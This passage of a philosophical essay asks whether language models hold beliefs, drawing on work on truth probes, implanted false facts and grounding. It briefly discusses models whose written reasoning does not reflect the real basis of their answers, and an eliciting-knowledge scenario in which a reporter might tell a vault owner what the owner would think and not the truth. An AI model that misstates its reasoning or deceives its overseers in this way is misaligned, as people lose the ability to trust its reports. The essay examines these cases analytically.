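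Modern language models often write out their reasoning in propositions before they answer. This would be a ready-made thought log if it were accurate, but Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the reasons models give are often not the ones behind their answers. The company with the automated interviewer would face the same problem with the written reasoning as with the stated reason.

### Prediction, pretence and text about balls

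Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does, at a fundamental level, is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution favours reproduction, but people form many true beliefs because these help them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Chalmers adds that developers usually train language models further to give true answers. These replies don't show that models track the truth, but they do show that describing the training isn't enough to rule it out.

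A more difficult objection is that a language model could represent thousands of points of view without holding any of them. The writers of its training text include experts, liars, novelists and people who are mistaken, and to predict them all well, the model mostly has to represent what each writer would say next. The vault's predictor might likewise represent the opinions of the thief and the guard without sharing them. A defender can reply that keeping track of the truth is an efficient way to predict what people write, since many writers are right about most ordinary things, and that later training pushes the model towards a single character that tries to be right.

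Researchers could test whether a representation functions like a belief of the model or only tracks what the current speaker accepts. Suppose a model writes dialogue for a coach who insists that baseballs are 22 cm wide. If the representation marks the coach's claim as true while the model writes his lines, it probably tracks what the speaker accepts. If it marks the claim as false, and the model orders boxes of the right size for baseballs after it stops writing the story, the representation functions more like a belief. The test would have to cover many characters and subjects, because a representation might track the speaker in fiction and the facts elsewhere.

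A small change in wording can also reverse a model's answer, which makes it unclear what the model believes. Chalmers takes a stable answer, right or wrong, as a sign of belief. He suggests that when the answer depends on the prompt, the model either has no stable belief and makes different judgements on different occasions, or is in one of the in-between states that Schwitzgebel describes in people. On this approach, inconsistent answers count against a particular belief, but not against the model having beliefs at all.

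In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarise Nicholas Shea's argument that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense and that the agent must have a way of keeping them coherent. If he is right, inconsistency is a more serious problem. It would be doubtful whether a model that acts as an agent but cannot notice and resolve conflicts among its representations has beliefs, even if most of its answers were steady.

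Some sceptics object that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things the text is about. It might learn that the word "ball" often follows "bat" without having any thoughts about balls. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that the representations in language models have content that doesn't depend on our interpretation or on having a body with senses. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things, much as a person who has never seen a platypus can talk about platypuses by using the word as others do. The objection applies less to models that also receive images, and less still to models that control a robot and can be wrong about where the ball is.

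John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that when neuroscientists call a state a representation, they often add nothing to describing it as a causal mediator, a link in the chain between input and behaviour. One could describe a truth direction this way too. Editing it changes the model's answer, but so would editing many other intermediate states. Krakauer and Ramsey think that whether a state counts as a representation should depend on how later computation uses it. By that standard, tests like the one with the umbrella matter more than further evidence that a probe is accurate.

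### When the measurements are in

Suppose researchers implant a false width for a baseball in a model, and the model passes every test for belief. It says in both English and French that 8 balls fit in the crate, and it keeps that answer when challenged. A probe that works across many subjects indicates that the model represents the false width as true. When the researchers shift that representation towards false, the model orders smaller boxes. The model also marks a speaker's claim about the width as false when it conflicts with the implanted width, such as when a character gives the real one.

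Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could accept all of this and still deny that the model believes anything, unless there were separate evidence that it was conscious. A follower of Fodor would want to know whether the state has parts like those of a sentence. Dennett would have little reason not to say that the model has beliefs. Chalmers thinks there are several belief-like notions, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. To avoid these disputes, he offers "generalised propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind and include maps and the states of thermostats.

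The wider term leaves out much of what people mean when they ask whether a model believes something. A thermostat represents the temperature in this generalised sense, but it can't recombine that representation with others, act on it in new ways or mislead anyone about it. Whether a particular language model can do these things is an empirical question about that model. It is also an empirical question whether the model's representation of truth works across subjects, whether it follows the facts or the current speaker, and whether editing it changes the model's decisions as well as its answers.

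People who want to use a model safely can often work on these questions without agreeing on whether to call its internal states beliefs. The owner of the diamond needs a direct translator, so engineers have to find the states the predictor relies on and distinguish them from its model of what the owner would think. Whether those states count as beliefs doesn't change what the reporter should output, although it may matter for other reasons, such as whether the system can be blamed for deceiving the owner.
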